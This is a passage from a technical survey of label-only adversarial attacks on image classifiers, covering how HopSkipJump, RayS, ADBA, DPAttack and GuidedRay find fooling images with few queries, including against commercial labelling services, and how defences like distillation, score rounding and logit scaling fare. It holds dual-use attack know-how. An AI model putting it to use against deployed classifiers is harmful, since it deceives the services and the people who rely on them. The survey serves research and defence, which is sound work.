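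The network's architecture made little difference. On CIFAR-10, the untargeted median after 1,000 queries was 0.56 for a ResNet and 0.48 for a DenseNet, a design with many more connections between layers. After 20,000 queries, the medians were 0.13 and 0.12. HopSkipJump uses no information about the architecture, so a small difference is expected. The result suggests that a defender gains little against this attack by hiding which of these designs a classifier uses. However, both are convolutional networks trained on the same images, so the result may not extend to very different models.

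Chen and colleagues also compared HopSkipJump with attacks that use gradients. On CIFAR-10, Carlini and Wagner's targeted attack reached an average ℓ2 distance of 0.33, which targeted HopSkipJump matched with 5,000 to 10,000 queries. On ImageNet, the gradient attack reached 0.96. Untargeted HopSkipJump, which has an easier goal, needed 10,000 to 15,000 queries to match that distance, and the targeted version did not match it within 25,000. Labels alone can thus replace gradients on small images with a moderate number of queries, but targeted attacks on large photographs needed more queries than the researchers allowed.

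### Slower results in another laboratory

An independent test was less favourable. In *SurFree*, Maho, Furon and Le Merrer (2020) compared HopSkipJump with their own attack on 350 ImageNet photographs. They used ResNet-18, a smaller relative of ResNet-50, and gave every attack the same starting image. The table shows the share of photographs for which HopSkipJump got within each of three ℓ2 distances of the original.

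| Queries | Within 30 | Within 10 | Within 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 56% | 13% | 7% |
| 1,000 | 88% | 23% | 9% |
| 2,000 | 98% | 40% | 13% |

Chen and colleagues' median of 9.75 means about half of their attacks got within a distance of 10 from the original image after 1,000 queries. In Maho and colleagues' test, fewer than a quarter did. The two tests used different networks, photographs and starting images, and it is unclear which difference explains the gap. The query counts in a paper are therefore a rough guide to how many queries an attack would need against another classifier.

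Maho and colleagues also plotted the distance after every query instead of every round, which revealed long plateaus. HopSkipJump's best image does not improve during probing, and the distance falls only when the attack steps outward and searches again. An attacker who runs out of queries partway through a batch of probes therefore gets no improvement from that batch.

Smaller batches shorten the plateaus. Maho and colleagues tried starting with 10 probes instead of 100. Under the published settings, this raises the number of rounds in 1,000 queries from 5 to about 17. Each direction is about a third as accurate, since accuracy grows with the square root of the number of probes. They concluded that batch size hardly affects how fast the attack converges, because the attack gains less per round but completes more rounds. With 10 initial probes, the mean distance after 10,000 queries was 3.48.

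### Why targeted attacks cost more

After 20,000 queries, targeted attacks on ImageNet had a median distance of 10.95, about 13 times the untargeted median. This corresponds to a typical change of about 7 brightness levels. After 1,000 queries, the typical change was about 47 levels, so the picture looked mostly like the image the attack started from.

Part of the reason is that the goal is harder. An untargeted attack on ImageNet can end in any of 999 wrong classes, whereas a targeted attack has to reach one particular region, which may be far away. The results on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which have images of the same size but 10 and 100 classes respectively, fit this explanation. With a ResNet and 20,000 queries, the targeted median was 1.6 times the untargeted one on CIFAR-10 and almost 5 times on CIFAR-100.

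The starting image also matters. An untargeted attack begins with a noisy version of the photograph, while a targeted attack begins with an unrelated picture. Chen and colleagues warn that starting from an unrelated picture may trap the attack near a part of the boundary that is far from the best one, and they leave choosing a better starting image to future work. They estimate that a good targeted example on ImageNet takes 10,000 to 20,000 queries, compared with about 1,000 for an untargeted one.

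### The precedent in watermarking

Researchers studying digital watermarks used yes-or-no answers to locate a boundary long before anyone attacked neural networks this way. A digital watermark is a faint pattern hidden in an image, often to mark it as copyrighted, and a detector with a secret key reports whether the pattern is present. To remove the watermark without spoiling the image, an attacker has to find a small change that turns the detector's "yes" into a "no", which is a label-only attack on a two-class classifier.

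Maho and colleagues trace the main ingredients of modern decision-based attacks, including the binary search to the boundary and the gradient estimate there, to watermarking research that began in 1997. They call HopSkipJump "very similar" to the Blind Newton Sensitivity Attack, which Comesaña, Pérez-Freire and Pérez-González designed to use only the detector's binary output (*The blind Newton sensitivity attack*, 2006). El Choubassi and Moulin made an early version of the argument that random errors average out, using the law of large numbers to prove that an earlier watermark attack converges (*New sensitivity analysis attack*, 2005).

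Researchers who studied evading classifiers had little contact with those who studied removing watermarks. In *Fraternal Twins*, Quiring, Arp and Rieck (2017) showed that the two tasks are the same optimisation problem, and argued that the two communities had developed similar attacks and defences without noticing. Two years later, Chen and colleagues cited none of the watermarking work.

The Blind Newton attack, described in *Breaking the BOWS Watermarking System* (Comesaña and Pérez-González, 2007), follows the same cycle as HopSkipJump but needs more queries to find its direction. It picks a random direction and uses bisection (binary search) to find how far the image must move that way before the watermark disappears. It then alters the direction slightly in a single pixel, repeats the bisection and records how the distance changes. Doing this for each pixel gives an estimate of the gradient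 of the distance. The attack uses this estimate to adjust the direction, repeatedly multiplying the step by 0.7 until the distance falls.

A 512 × 512 image has 262,144 pixels, so one full estimate would take 2.6 million detector calls at ten calls per bisection. A HopSkipJump probe changes every pixel value at once and takes one query, so a hundred queries are enough to give a usable direction. Comesaña and Pérez-González point out that the older attack can also make progress without a full estimate, using only a small number of gradient entries.

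Comesaña and Pérez-González tested the Blind Newton attack on three images from a public contest called Break Our Watermarking System. The organisers had limited the number of detector calls per day to hinder this kind of attack, so the researchers first found the secret key through nine days of exhaustive search and then ran the detector on their own computers. One pass of the attack removed all three watermarks, with typical changes of only 0.3 to 0.4 brightness levels. But when a reviewer copied the attacked images out of the paper's PDF file and ran the detector on them, it found the watermark again, and the researchers reproduced this for two of the three. A very small disturbance can push an image that is just past the boundary back across it. HopSkipJump also leaves its image just past the boundary, because it ends with a binary search.

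## Later label-only attacks and how few queries they need

Most label-only attacks since the Boundary Attack save queries by measuring the distance to the decision boundary, treating the boundary as flat, searching fewer directions, or comparing directions without measuring them exactly. The newest attacks also look for a better starting point.

### Turning labels into distances

The label changes only at the boundary, so Cheng, Le and colleagues (2018), in *Query-Efficient Hard-label Black-box Attack*, replaced it with a quantity that usually changes smoothly, the distance g(θ) from the original photograph to the boundary in direction θ. The attacker can find g(θ) by binary search and then look for the direction that makes it smallest.

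In the earlier two-dimensional example, with the original at (0, 0) and the boundary where the first coordinate is 1, the direction (0.6, 0.8) reaches the boundary at a distance of 1/0.6 = 1.67. Turning slightly to (0.7, 0.71) shortens the distance to 1.43. The Opt Attack measures such differences for 20 random changes of direction, averages them into an estimate of the gradient of g, and uses it to choose a direction that reduces g.

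Each measurement needs a binary search, which can take tens of queries. On ImageNet with a ResNet-50, the Opt Attack's average ℓ2 distance was 4.71 after about 127,000 queries, compared with 5.98 for the Boundary Attack after about 123,000. The Opt Attack also fooled gradient-boosted decision trees, which have no usable gradients even for someone with full access to the model.

*Sign-OPT* (Cheng, Singh and colleagues, 2019) skips the binary search when it only needs to know whether a new direction is better. It tests the point at the old distance in the new direction, which takes one query. In the example, moving 1.67 along (0.7, 0.71) gives (1.17, 1.19), which has a wrong label, so the boundary must be nearer in that direction. Sign-OPT averages 200 such answers, much as HopSkipJump does, and measures the distance only after changing direction. After 30,000 queries on ResNet-50, its average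 ℓ2 distance was 2.99, compared with 16.77 for the Opt Attack. On MNIST and CIFAR-10 it performed about as well as HopSkipJump, which was slightly faster at first but sometimes ended farther from the original.

*RayS* (Chen and Gu, 2020) still minimises the distance to the decision boundary but doesn't estimate gradients. It changes every pixel value by the same amount r, which suits the ℓ∞ measure, so a direction is a list of plus and minus signs. The attack flips the signs of a block of values and sends one query at the smallest r found so far. If the label is still correct, RayS discards the flip. Otherwise, a binary search finds the new, smaller r. The blocks start large and shrink as the attack proceeds.

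Suppose an image has four pixel values, and its label changes when 3a + 2b − c − 2d reaches 0.8, where a, b, c and d are the changes to those values and each is either +r or −r. If all four signs are positive, the sum is 2r, so r must be 0.4. Flipping the first two signs makes the sum −8r, which never reaches 0.8, and one query is enough to reject this choice. Flipping the last two instead makes the sum 8r, so r falls to 0.1. Flipping neighbouring signs together works quickly here because neighbouring values need the same sign, which is often true of photographs.

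RayS fooled ResNet-50 on 99.8% of images within 10,000 queries when each pixel could change by at most 0.05, or about 13 brightness levels out of 255. Successful attacks averaged 574 queries. In the same test, Sign-OPT succeeded on 36.0% of images and HopSkipJump on 19.9%, but both are primarily ℓ2 attacks.

### Using the geometry of a flat boundary

If the boundary is flat, an attacker can calculate part of the path instead of searching for it. SurFree draws a semicircle whose diameter runs from the original photograph to the current image on the boundary. Lines from any point on a semicircle to the two ends of its diameter meet at a right angle. So where the semicircle meets the boundary again, the line to the original is perpendicular to the boundary, as it must be at the nearest point. In the example, the semicircle between (0, 0) and (1, 1.33) meets the boundary again at (1, 0), the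 closest boundary point to the original.

In a full-size image, the semicircle lies in a single plane, so searching along it finds only the nearest boundary point in that plane. SurFree tries many random planes and avoids the queries that HopSkipJump uses to estimate a direction.

The Tangent Attack of 2021 keeps HopSkipJump's estimate but changes the outward step. From (1, 1.33), HopSkipJump takes a step of length 1 straight across the boundary to (2, 1.33), and the search back towards the original ends at a distance of 1.20 from it. The Tangent Attack chooses the step of length 1 whose return line just touches the circle formed by the endpoints of all such steps. That step leads to (1.28, 0.37), and the search back ends at a distance of 1.04.

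GeoDA, from 2020, uses the estimated perpendicular more directly, travelling along it from the original photograph until the label changes. In the example, a perfect estimate leads straight to (1, 0). But HopSkipJump's first estimate on an ImageNet image has a cosine of only about 0.02 with the true perpendicular. If the boundary stayed flat, the path in that direction would be about 50 times the shortest distance, so the method depends on a better estimate.

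### Searching fewer directions

QEBA, also from 2020, improves the estimate by drawing its probes from a smaller set of patterns, such as low frequencies, which vary smoothly across the image. If an attack uses 28 × 28 smooth patterns in each colour channel, it has 2,352 in total, 64 times fewer than the 150,528 pixel values. The cosine grows with the square root of the number of probes per dimension, so 100 probes give a cosine of about 0.16 instead of 0.02.

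This figure applies only to the part of the gradient that the patterns can express. If that part has half the gradient's length, the overall cosine is 0.08, still four times better than before. A random set of 2,352 patterns would typically express only an eighth of the length, which would cancel the whole gain. The method therefore works only if classifiers are unusually sensitive to smooth changes. *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found this in three ImageNet networks of different designs, where sensitivity generally fell from low to high frequencies.

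Bayesian optimisation fits a statistical model to the results of earlier queries and uses that model to choose the next query. It works poorly with many variables, so attacks based on it also search a small space of smooth patterns.

### Comparing directions without measuring them

RayS runs a binary search whenever a flip helps, and locating the boundary to within 0.001 takes about 10 queries. *ADBA* (Wang, Zuo and colleagues, 2024) avoids most of these searches. It flips two neighbouring blocks separately to get two new directions, then tests both at the same distance r. If the image is misclassified in only one direction, that direction is better. If it is misclassified in both, the attack lowers r, and if in neither, it raises r again.

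Suppose the smallest r so far is 0.4, and two new directions reach the boundary at 0.11 and 0.31. The classifier gives a wrong label at 0.4 along both directions, but at 0.2 along only the first. These four queries are enough to identify the first direction as the better one, though they establish only that its boundary lies within 0.2.

Four queries per comparison is also the expected number under ideal conditions. Let a be the probability that a direction reaches the boundary within the tested distance r. If the two directions' distances to the boundary are independent, their answers differ with probability 2a(1 − a), which has a maximum of ½ at a = ½. A comparison then takes two rounds of two queries on average. The ADBA-md version chooses r to bring a close to ½, and needed 3.4 to 3.9 queries per comparison on six ImageNet networks. On ResNet-50 it averaged 686 queries per successful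 attack, compared with 1,244 for RayS, and both succeeded on about 99% of images.

### Attacks from 2025 and 2026

Three recent attacks reduce the number of queries mainly near the start of the search. All three need only the top label from the model, and the two targeted ones also need at least one image of the target class.

*Accelerating Targeted Hard-Label Adversarial Attacks in Low-Query Black-Box Settings* (Swaminathan and Akgün, 2025) presents the Targeted Edge-informed Attack (TEA), which starts with a picture of the target class. TEA blends this picture towards the original photograph while largely preserving the edges of objects, which help to keep the target label. It then repeats this in small patches. When progress stalls, it switches to CGBA-H, which combines SurFree's semicircles with an estimate of the boundary's orientation.

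Swaminathan and Akgün tested 1,000 pairs of ImageNet pictures on ResNet-50, ResNet-101, VGG16 and a vision transformer, a network that processes an image as a sequence of patches. They focused on budgets below 1,000 queries and measured success by the percentage cut in the ℓ2 distance between the two pictures, with no fixed perturbation limit. TEA needed 251 queries on average for a 60% cut, against 845 for the next fastest attack. However, its median distance on ResNet-50 was still 53 after 300 queries, a typical change of about 35 brightness levels. By 5,000 queries, TEA followed by CGBA-H had a median of 18.3, against 18.4 for the best rival.

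Liu and colleagues designed their DPAttack for untargeted attacks. It measures how strongly each frequency varies within the photograph, generates random noise in the same proportions and keeps only the sign of each value. This takes no queries, yet on ResNet-50 the median distance to the boundary in the resulting direction was 0.069, compared with 0.533 for RayS's starting direction. The limit in the main test was 0.05, so the attack typically started close to success. It then flips runs of equal signs, whereas flipping RayS's fixed blocks would break up the pattern.

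On 200 ImageNet images, DPAttack fooled ResNet-50 on 55.0% within 50 queries, 97.5% within 1,000 and all of them within 3,000. A version that used the block size with the best overall results succeeded on 20.5% within five queries, but a real attacker would not know that size in advance. DPAttack did much worse against an ImageNet network that had undergone adversarial training, which means training on adversarial examples to learn to resist them. It succeeded on 48.5% of images within 1,000 queries. Liu and colleagues also tested the attack on four commercial image-labelling services, from Google, Imagga, Tencent and Baidu. With a limit of 0.05, it succeeded on 75% to 100% of images, and successful attacks averaged about 20 queries.

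RayS often fails at targeted attacks because flipping blocks of signs rarely leads to one particular class. *GuidedRay* (Yuan, Shen and colleagues, 2026) uses a picture of the target class to find a starting direction. It subtracts the original photograph from a rotated, cropped, recoloured or noisy copy of this picture and keeps the sign of each difference. It then uses one query to check whether the resulting direction reaches the target class. If it does, GuidedRay shrinks the change using RayS's block flips. If not, it tries another copy.

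Yuan and colleagues attacked 1,000 images from each of three collections, using up to 5,000 queries per image. The table gives the success rates at 5,000 queries for attacks using one picture of the target class.

| Images and network | ℓ∞ limit | GuidedRay | Best rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-50 | 0.03 | 81.0% | 69.5% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-50 | 0.03 | 30.4% | 26.1% |
| ImageNet, DenseNet-121 | 0.2 | 40.2% | 35.5% |

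The ImageNet limit allows changes of up to 51 brightness levels, which are easy to see. Even so, GuidedRay found a starting direction for only 42.0% of the images within 10,000 queries, so nearly all its failures happened before it could begin shrinking the change. With 30 pictures of the target class, its success rate at 5,000 queries rose to 77.4%. Against an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, it succeeded on only 5.7% of images with one picture.

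### How far query counts have fallen

The table compares untargeted attacks on a ResNet-50 that classifies ImageNet photographs. The ℓ2 results come from Cheng and colleagues' Sign-OPT paper, and the ℓ∞ results from Liu and colleagues.

| Attack | Year | Perturbation limit | Queries allowed | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary Attack | 2017 | ℓ2, 3.0 | 160,000 | 41.6% |
| Opt Attack | 2018 | ℓ2, 3.0 | 160,000 | 34.0% |
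| Sign-OPT | 2019 | ℓ2, 3.0 | 30,000 | 50.0% |
| HopSkipJump | 2019 | ℓ∞, 0.05 | 5,000 | 21.0% |
| RayS | 2020 | ℓ∞, 0.05 | 200 | 51.0% |
| ADBA | 2024 | ℓ∞, 0.05 | 100 | 49.5% |
| DPAttack | 2026 | ℓ∞, 0.05 | 50 | 55.0% |

The number of queries needed to fool the classifier on about half the images fell by a factor of four between RayS and DPAttack. The much larger drop from Sign-OPT to RayS is misleading, because the two attacks had different limits on how much they could change an image. Sign-OPT had to stay within an ℓ2 distance of 3.0. RayS could change each of the 150,528 values by up to 0.05, which allows an ℓ2 distance of up to 19.4, more than six times as large.

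HopSkipJump's result also depends on who ran the test. In its inventors' test, the median attack was close to the 0.05 limit after 1,000 queries. Liu and colleagues found that only 21% of attacks met the limit within 5,000 queries, and Chen and Gu found 19.9% within 10,000. RayS averaged 574 queries on ResNet-50 in its inventors' test and 1,244 in a later test by Wang and colleagues. The later test used the newest available weights, which may explain some of the difference. It is therefore safer to compare success rates from the same test than query counts from different papers.

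Targeted and untargeted figures are not comparable either. On the same DenseNet-121, GuidedRay's untargeted version succeeded on 93.9% of images within 5,000 queries, with a limit of only 0.03. Image size also affects the number of queries, but a fixed ℓ∞ limit partly offsets this because a larger image has more values to change. RayS averaged 793 queries on CIFAR-10's small images with a limit of 0.031, more than the figure originally reported for ImageNet with a limit of 0.05.

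Average query counts can also make a weak attack look efficient, because they usually cover only successful attempts. In Chen and Gu's test on Inception-v3, another ImageNet network, HopSkipJump averaged 652 queries but succeeded on only 23.7% of images, while RayS averaged 748 and succeeded on 98.9%.

### What limits further savings

A yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit of information. After q answers, an attack can have reached at most 2^q different estimates of the boundary's orientation. In n dimensions, the directions whose cosine with any one estimate is at least ζ make up no more than a fraction e^(−nζ²/2) of all directions. An attack that must achieve this cosine whatever the boundary's orientation therefore needs enough possible estimates to cover every direction:

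q ≥ nζ² / (2 ln 2) ≈ 0.72 nζ²

For an ImageNet image, reaching a cosine of 0.02 takes at least 43 queries, and HopSkipJump uses about 100. Reaching 0.5 takes at least 27,000, and HopSkipJump uses about 79,000, so it is within a factor of three of the minimum in both cases. An attack that chooses its queries at random and has to succeed only half the time could need at best one query fewer than the minimum.

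The bound assumes the attacker knows nothing about the boundary's orientation beforehand, and it covers only the estimate at one point. To reduce queries further, an attack must use prior knowledge or accept a less accurate direction. QEBA and DPAttack use knowledge about which frequencies affect classifiers, while TEA and GuidedRay use images of the target class.

The published theory mostly gives upper bounds on the number of steps needed. Cheng and colleagues proved that, if g is smooth, the Opt Attack reaches a point where g is nearly level within a number of steps proportional to n. This doesn't rule out a faster attack, and the nearly level point may not be the best one.

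Liu and colleagues proved a lower bound for attacks that keep dividing an image into fixed halves, as RayS does. If the correct signs form blocks, with the same sign throughout each block, then recovering all the signs takes a number of queries at least proportional to the sum of log₂(n/b) over the blocks, where n is the number of values in the image and b is the number in each block. For a block of one value in an ImageNet image, the logarithm is about 17. They assumed that the starting direction is slightly better than chance. The bound does not cover other kinds of search, and an attack rarely needs to recover every sign.

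Liu and colleagues examined the largest 2% of gradient values in convolutional networks and found that the signs changed almost from one value to the next. Large blocks make fast early progress, but they mix values that need opposite signs. To exploit the remaining values, an attack has to test much smaller blocks, and there are many more of them.

Curved boundaries increase the number of queries needed because an estimate made at one point becomes less accurate as the image moves. Following a semicircle leads to the nearest boundary point in its plane only if the boundary is flat there, so the attack must keep correcting its direction. Liu and colleagues expect curvature to be a bigger problem for targeted attacks, where the regions are narrower and their boundaries more sharply curved.

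Extra queries sometimes don't help, because there may be no adversarial example within the perturbation limit. Chen and Gu allowed RayS 40,000 queries per image against a CIFAR-10 network with adversarial training. The attack reduced the network's accuracy from 87.4% to 54.0%, while a strong gradient attack reduced it to 50.6%. On a network defended by adversarial interpolation training, the gradient attack left accuracy at 75.3%, but RayS reduced it to 46.9% using only labels.

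## What withholding gradients and scores costs the attacker

RayS, using only labels, found adversarial examples that a strong gradient-based attack had missed on the network defended by adversarial interpolation training. This can happen under gradient masking, where a model's gradients vanish or point in unhelpful directions but its decision boundary stays close to the data. Tests on masked networks show that an attacker loses little by having only labels.

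### Masked gradients

A defender can mask gradients by adding a component that has none, such as a decision tree. Defensive distillation, the best-known form of masking, instead trains a network whose gradients vanish. It adds a temperature T to the softmax function:

probability of class i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ exp(z_j / T)

Here z_i is the logit for class i, and the sum runs over all classes. A higher temperature makes the probabilities more even. As Brendel and colleagues explain, the defender does the following:

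1. Train a first network at a high temperature.
2. Train a second network, with the same architecture and temperature, to reproduce the first network's probabilities.
3. Run the second network at a temperature of 1.

Suppose T is 40, and the second network learns to give one digit a probability of 0.88 and a single other digit the rest. That takes a logit gap of 80, because 80/40 = 2 and 1/(1 + e⁻²) = 0.88. At a temperature of 1, the same gap gives a probability so close to 1 that 32-bit arithmetic rounds it to 1. Many attacks follow the gradient of the training loss, which is proportional to 1 minus this probability, so they get a gradient of zero. The predicted label is the same at both temperatures, because dividing every logit by the same number does not change which is largest.

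Distillation initially cut the success rate of gradient attacks from nearly 100% to 0.5%. Carlini and Wagner restored it to almost 100% by applying the same attacks to the logits, which do not saturate.

An attacker who uses only labels does not need that repair. Brendel and colleagues ran the Boundary Attack on ordinary and distilled networks and measured the median squared ℓ2 distance per pixel value. The fast gradient sign method failed on both distilled networks.

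| Images | Ordinary network | Distilled network | Increase in plain ℓ2 distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 3.6 × 10⁻³ | 4.2 × 10⁻³ | 8% |
| CIFAR-10 | 5.6 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ | 52% |

Brendel and colleagues call these perturbations fairly similar in size. That understates the difference on CIFAR-10, but even there the typical change was less than one brightness level out of 255. A distilled network is also trained separately, so its boundary may not be in exactly the same place.

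HopSkipJump gave similar results. Chen and colleagues let it change each pixel of an MNIST digit by up to 0.3, a large but usual limit for these images. It fooled a distilled network on 86% of digits with 1,000 queries and 99% with 50,000. Against an adversarially trained network, with the same limit and 50,000 queries, it succeeded on only 11%, while an iterative gradient attack succeeded on 7.4%.

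Adversarial training resists both kinds of attack because it moves the boundary away from the data, leaving fewer adversarial examples within the perturbation limit. In *RobustBlack*, Djilani and Ghamizi (2024) also found that even the most advanced of 13 black-box attacks had limited success against simple adversarially trained models on ImageNet. A defender can therefore use a label-only attack to test for gradient masking, which is probably present if the attack succeeds where gradient attacks fail.

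### How an attacker uses scores

An attacker without gradients can estimate them from scores. The earlier cat photograph had scores of 0.55 for cat and 0.40 for dog, so S, the best rival's score minus the original class's score, was −0.15. The attacker wants to raise S above zero. They add a random pattern u, scaled by a small number μ, and compute

g = (S(x + μu) − S(x)) / μ × u

Suppose μ = 0.01 and S rises from −0.150 to −0.147. The attacker weights this pattern by the slope, 0.003/0.01 = 0.3. If another pattern lowers S to −0.151, its weight is −0.1. The attacker estimates the gradient by averaging many weighted patterns. HopSkipJump averages its probes in much the same way, but weights each one only by which side of the boundary it reached.

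ZOO, a 2017 attack, changes one pixel value at a time. Estimating the full gradient this way for an ImageNet image would take 150,529 queries, one for each value and one for the unchanged image, so ZOO updates only a small selection of values at each step. Natural evolution strategies (NES), which Ilyas and colleagues used in their 2018 attack, change all the values at once in random directions.

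*Square Attack*, by Andriushchenko and colleagues, describes an attack that doesn't estimate the gradient. It changes square patches at random positions while keeping the total change close to the permitted maximum, and it keeps a patch if the scores improve. This is trial and error, like the Boundary Attack, but the scores let it choose between two images that the classifier still labels "cat".

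Scores can also mislead an attacker. If a distilled network reports a probability of exactly 1 both before and after a small change to the image, the score difference is zero. Brendel and colleagues note that some robust training methods create similar plateaus around the training images. A label-only attack avoids the plateau by working at the decision boundary.

### How many queries scores save

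Dashtbani, Dousti Gandomani and Sadeghzadeh (*Random Logit Scaling*, 2026) ran several score-based attacks against a ResNet-50 on 1,000 ImageNet photographs, with an ℓ∞ limit of 0.05 and at most 10,000 queries per image. Chen and Gu had tested RayS on the same architecture with the same limits, though not necessarily with the same photographs or weights. All the attacks in the table are untargeted.

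| Attack | Answer used | Success rate | Average queries per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square Attack | Scores | 100% | 74 |
| SignHunter | Scores | 100% | 314 |
| Bandits | Scores | 99.6% | 428 |
| NES | Scores | 99.3% | 1,406 |
| RayS | Label | 99.8% | 574 |

Withholding scores raises the number of queries from 74 to 574, nearly eight times as many, if the attacker would otherwise use Square Attack. An attacker using NES would need fewer queries after switching to RayS, even though RayS doesn't see scores, so the search method can matter more than the extra information.

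The gap in queries between score-based and label-only attacks has narrowed greatly. *BO-DBA* (2021) contrasts score-based attacks that needed fewer than a thousand queries with the Boundary Attack, which needed millions to match the best gradient attacks. *RoBIC* (2021) listed just two label-only attacks, SurFree and RayS, that needed fewer than a thousand queries on ImageNet. DPAttack needed only 50 queries to fool a ResNet-50 on more than half of the images. Dashtbani and colleagues still describe score-based attacks as needing dozens of queries and label-only attacks as needing thousands, which is out of date for untargeted attacks.

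Scores probably save an attacker more queries in targeted attacks than in untargeted ones. Ilyas and colleagues' targeted attack needed over 200 times as many queries without scores. Newer label-only attacks need fewer queries, but even GuidedRay failed on most ImageNet photographs when it had only one picture of the target class.

Even full scores give an attacker limited help when the permitted change is tiny. *BlackboxBench* (Zheng, Yan and colleagues, 2023) compared 29 query-based attacks, including 16 that use scores. The best score-based attack succeeded on 31% of images when changes were limited to one brightness level, while every score-based attack except NES reached 100% at a limit of 32 levels. The most efficient score-based and decision-based attacks also used a substitute model.

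### What one answer can tell the attacker

A yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit of information. The top label among 1,000 classes can carry about ten bits (log₂ 1,000), but only if every class is equally likely. Near a boundary between two classes, only those two labels are likely, so the label again carries at most one bit.

An answer carries less information when the attacker can predict it. If a small change has a 1% chance of altering the label, the answer carries only 0.08 bits on average. For an ordinary photograph the chance is usually far lower, so HopSkipJump probes only at the boundary, where each answer carries an average of 0.65 bits even if only one probe in six gets the rarer answer.

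A score reported to four decimal places has 10,001 possible values, so it can carry up to 13 bits. It is less than 13 times as useful as a label, because the attacker needs only the part of that information that reveals a better direction. Suppose the boundary is flat, the attacker is exactly on it, and the number of probes B is much smaller than the number of pixel values n. The cosine between the estimated and true directions is then about √(B/n) with exact scores and √(2/π) × √(B/n) with labels. For 100 probes on an ImageNet image, these are 0.026 and 0.021. A label-only attacker needs π/2 times as many probes, or 57% more, to match the estimate from exact scores.

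Labels are therefore almost as good as scores for estimating a direction at the boundary. Scores save queries mainly because they are also useful away from the boundary. With scores, the attacker can start at the original photograph, skip the binary searches and see whether each step has helped, even while the label stays the same.

### Rounding scores or returning only a few

A service can round its scores instead of removing them. Suppose a network gives a photograph a score of 0.99997 for "cat", and the service rounds this to 1.00. With only two classes, the true score corresponds to a logit gap of 10.4. The reported score stays at 1.00 until the true score falls below 0.995, where the gap is 5.3. The gap is zero at the decision boundary, so the reported score gives the attacker no guidance for about the first half of the way there.

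After that, rounding helps the defender less. The reported score changes from 1.00 to 0.99 at one threshold and from 0.99 to 0.98 at the next. Each threshold acts as a decision boundary closer to the photograph than the real one, so an attacker can estimate a direction there from two-valued answers. Rounding also does little for a photograph with a true score of 0.55, since a change of 0.01 is still visible. Rounding doesn't reduce accuracy, because the service can choose the label before it rounds.

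An attacker can partly reconstruct scores even when the service returns none. Ilyas and colleagues added random noise to an image many times and recorded the labels. *Blacklight* (2020) describes the result as a proxy for the softmax probability. If 70 of 100 noisy copies keep the target label, the proxy is 0.70, with a standard error of about 0.05. Halving the error requires quadrupling the number of noisy copies, which helps explain why the attack needed millions of queries.

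Returning the scores of only the top few classes hinders targeted attacks more than untargeted ones. In an untargeted attack, the original class stays on top until the attack succeeds, so the attacker can always see its score and track its fall. In a targeted attack, the target class may not be among those returned until the image already resembles it. The attacker can start from a picture of the target class and keep that class on top, but the label-only SignFlip's win in Suya and colleagues' test suggests that the scores then give little advantage over labels alone.

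Returning the top few labels without scores also doesn't reduce accuracy. But a targeted attacker can still follow their ranking, and the labels can help someone identify the model.

### Adding noise

Random noise can hide the small score differences that an attacker measures. Suppose a probe changes S by 0.003 and the service adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.03. The attacker must query the original image and the probe about 200 times each before the random error in the difference shrinks to the size of the change. Larger probes require fewer queries, but they measure the slope less accurately where the scores curve.

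Dashtbani and colleagues compared defences that add randomness in different places. Random noise defence adds it to the image, boundary defence to the logits, and randomized feature defence to values inside the network. Their own method, random logit scaling, multiplies all the logits by the same random number and draws a new number for each query. The table gives the success rates of two attacks on the same ResNet-50 as before.

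| Defence | Accuracy lost (percentage points) | Square Attack | NES |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 100% | 99.3% |
| Image noise, standard deviation 0.01 | 0.9 | 85.9% | 97.0% |
| Image noise, standard deviation 0.02 | 2.1 | 75.5% | 83.8% |
| Logit noise | 2.2 | 87.8% | 78.4% |
| Noise inside the network | 0.2 | 77.5% | 79.6% |
| Logit scaling, factor 0.5 to 10 | 0 | 59.6% | 57.8% |
| Logit scaling, factor 0.5 to 1,000 | 0 | 48.5% | 56.9% |

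Logit scaling does not reduce accuracy, because multiplying every logit by the same positive number leaves their order unchanged. But it makes the scores less trustworthy, which would hurt a user who acts only on confident answers. On CIFAR-10, the average gap between a ResNet-18's stated confidence and its actual accuracy rose from 2.7% to 4.0% with the narrower range of factors.

Attackers can average the noise away by repeating queries. Dashtbani and colleagues limited Square Attack to 1,000 steps on the CIFAR-10 network. Raising the number of queries per step from one to ten increased the attack's success rate from 57% to 83% against the weaker image noise. Against logit scaling, the same change increased it from 40% to 55% with factors from 0.5 to 10, and only from 36% to 43% with the widest range of factors.

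An attacker who receives precise scores for every class may be able to undo the scaling more easily by using the ratios of the gaps between logits. If three logits are 5, 4 and 1, the top one leads the others by 1 and 4. Multiplying all three by 3 turns these gaps into 3 and 12, but their ratio is still one to four because the random factor cancels out. Very large factors interfere with this when the service returns probabilities, because the smaller probabilities round to zero.

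Defences that replace randomness with a fixed rule have a different weakness. Adversarial Attack on Attackers (AAA) alters the scores so that, over parts of the search, steps that help the attacker appear to have failed. Dashtbani and colleagues bypassed it by making Square Attack reverse its goal after ten unsuccessful steps in a row. This raised the attack's success rate on CIFAR-10 from 46% to 81%, but also raised the average number of queries from 115 to 2,946. Work on defences against score-based attacks continued in 2026 with *Dashed Line Defense* and *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion*.

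A defence that changes only the scores cannot protect a classifier better than returning the label alone, because an attacker can ignore the scores. Logit scaling limited Square Attack's success to about half of the ImageNet photographs, but it would not affect RayS, which uses only labels. Dashtbani and colleagues acknowledge this limit. Such defences make most sense for a service whose customers need scores.

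Noise added to the image or inside the network can also change labels, so it can hinder a label-only attack. Image noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 typically moves an image about 0.01 towards or away from a flat boundary. A HopSkipJump probe sent from an ℓ2 distance of 10 moves it only about 0.00000017, nearly 60,000 times less. The noise hides the probe's effect, so the attacker must use much longer probes, which give a less accurate direction if the boundary curves.

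The finished adversarial image needs hardly any extra change to withstand the noise. If it lies 0.02 beyond a flat boundary, the label stays wrong about 98% of the time. Such noise increases the number of queries the search needs without making the classifier much more robust.

Chen and colleagues tested HopSkipJump against region-based classification, which labels many randomly altered copies of an image and takes a majority vote. The attack was unstable until they made its binary search less precise. With 2,000 queries, it then succeeded on 82% of MNIST digits within an ℓ∞ distance of 0.3 and 93% within an ℓ2 distance of 3. Voting removes much of the randomness, so a defence that returns a single noisy answer per query may be harder to attack.

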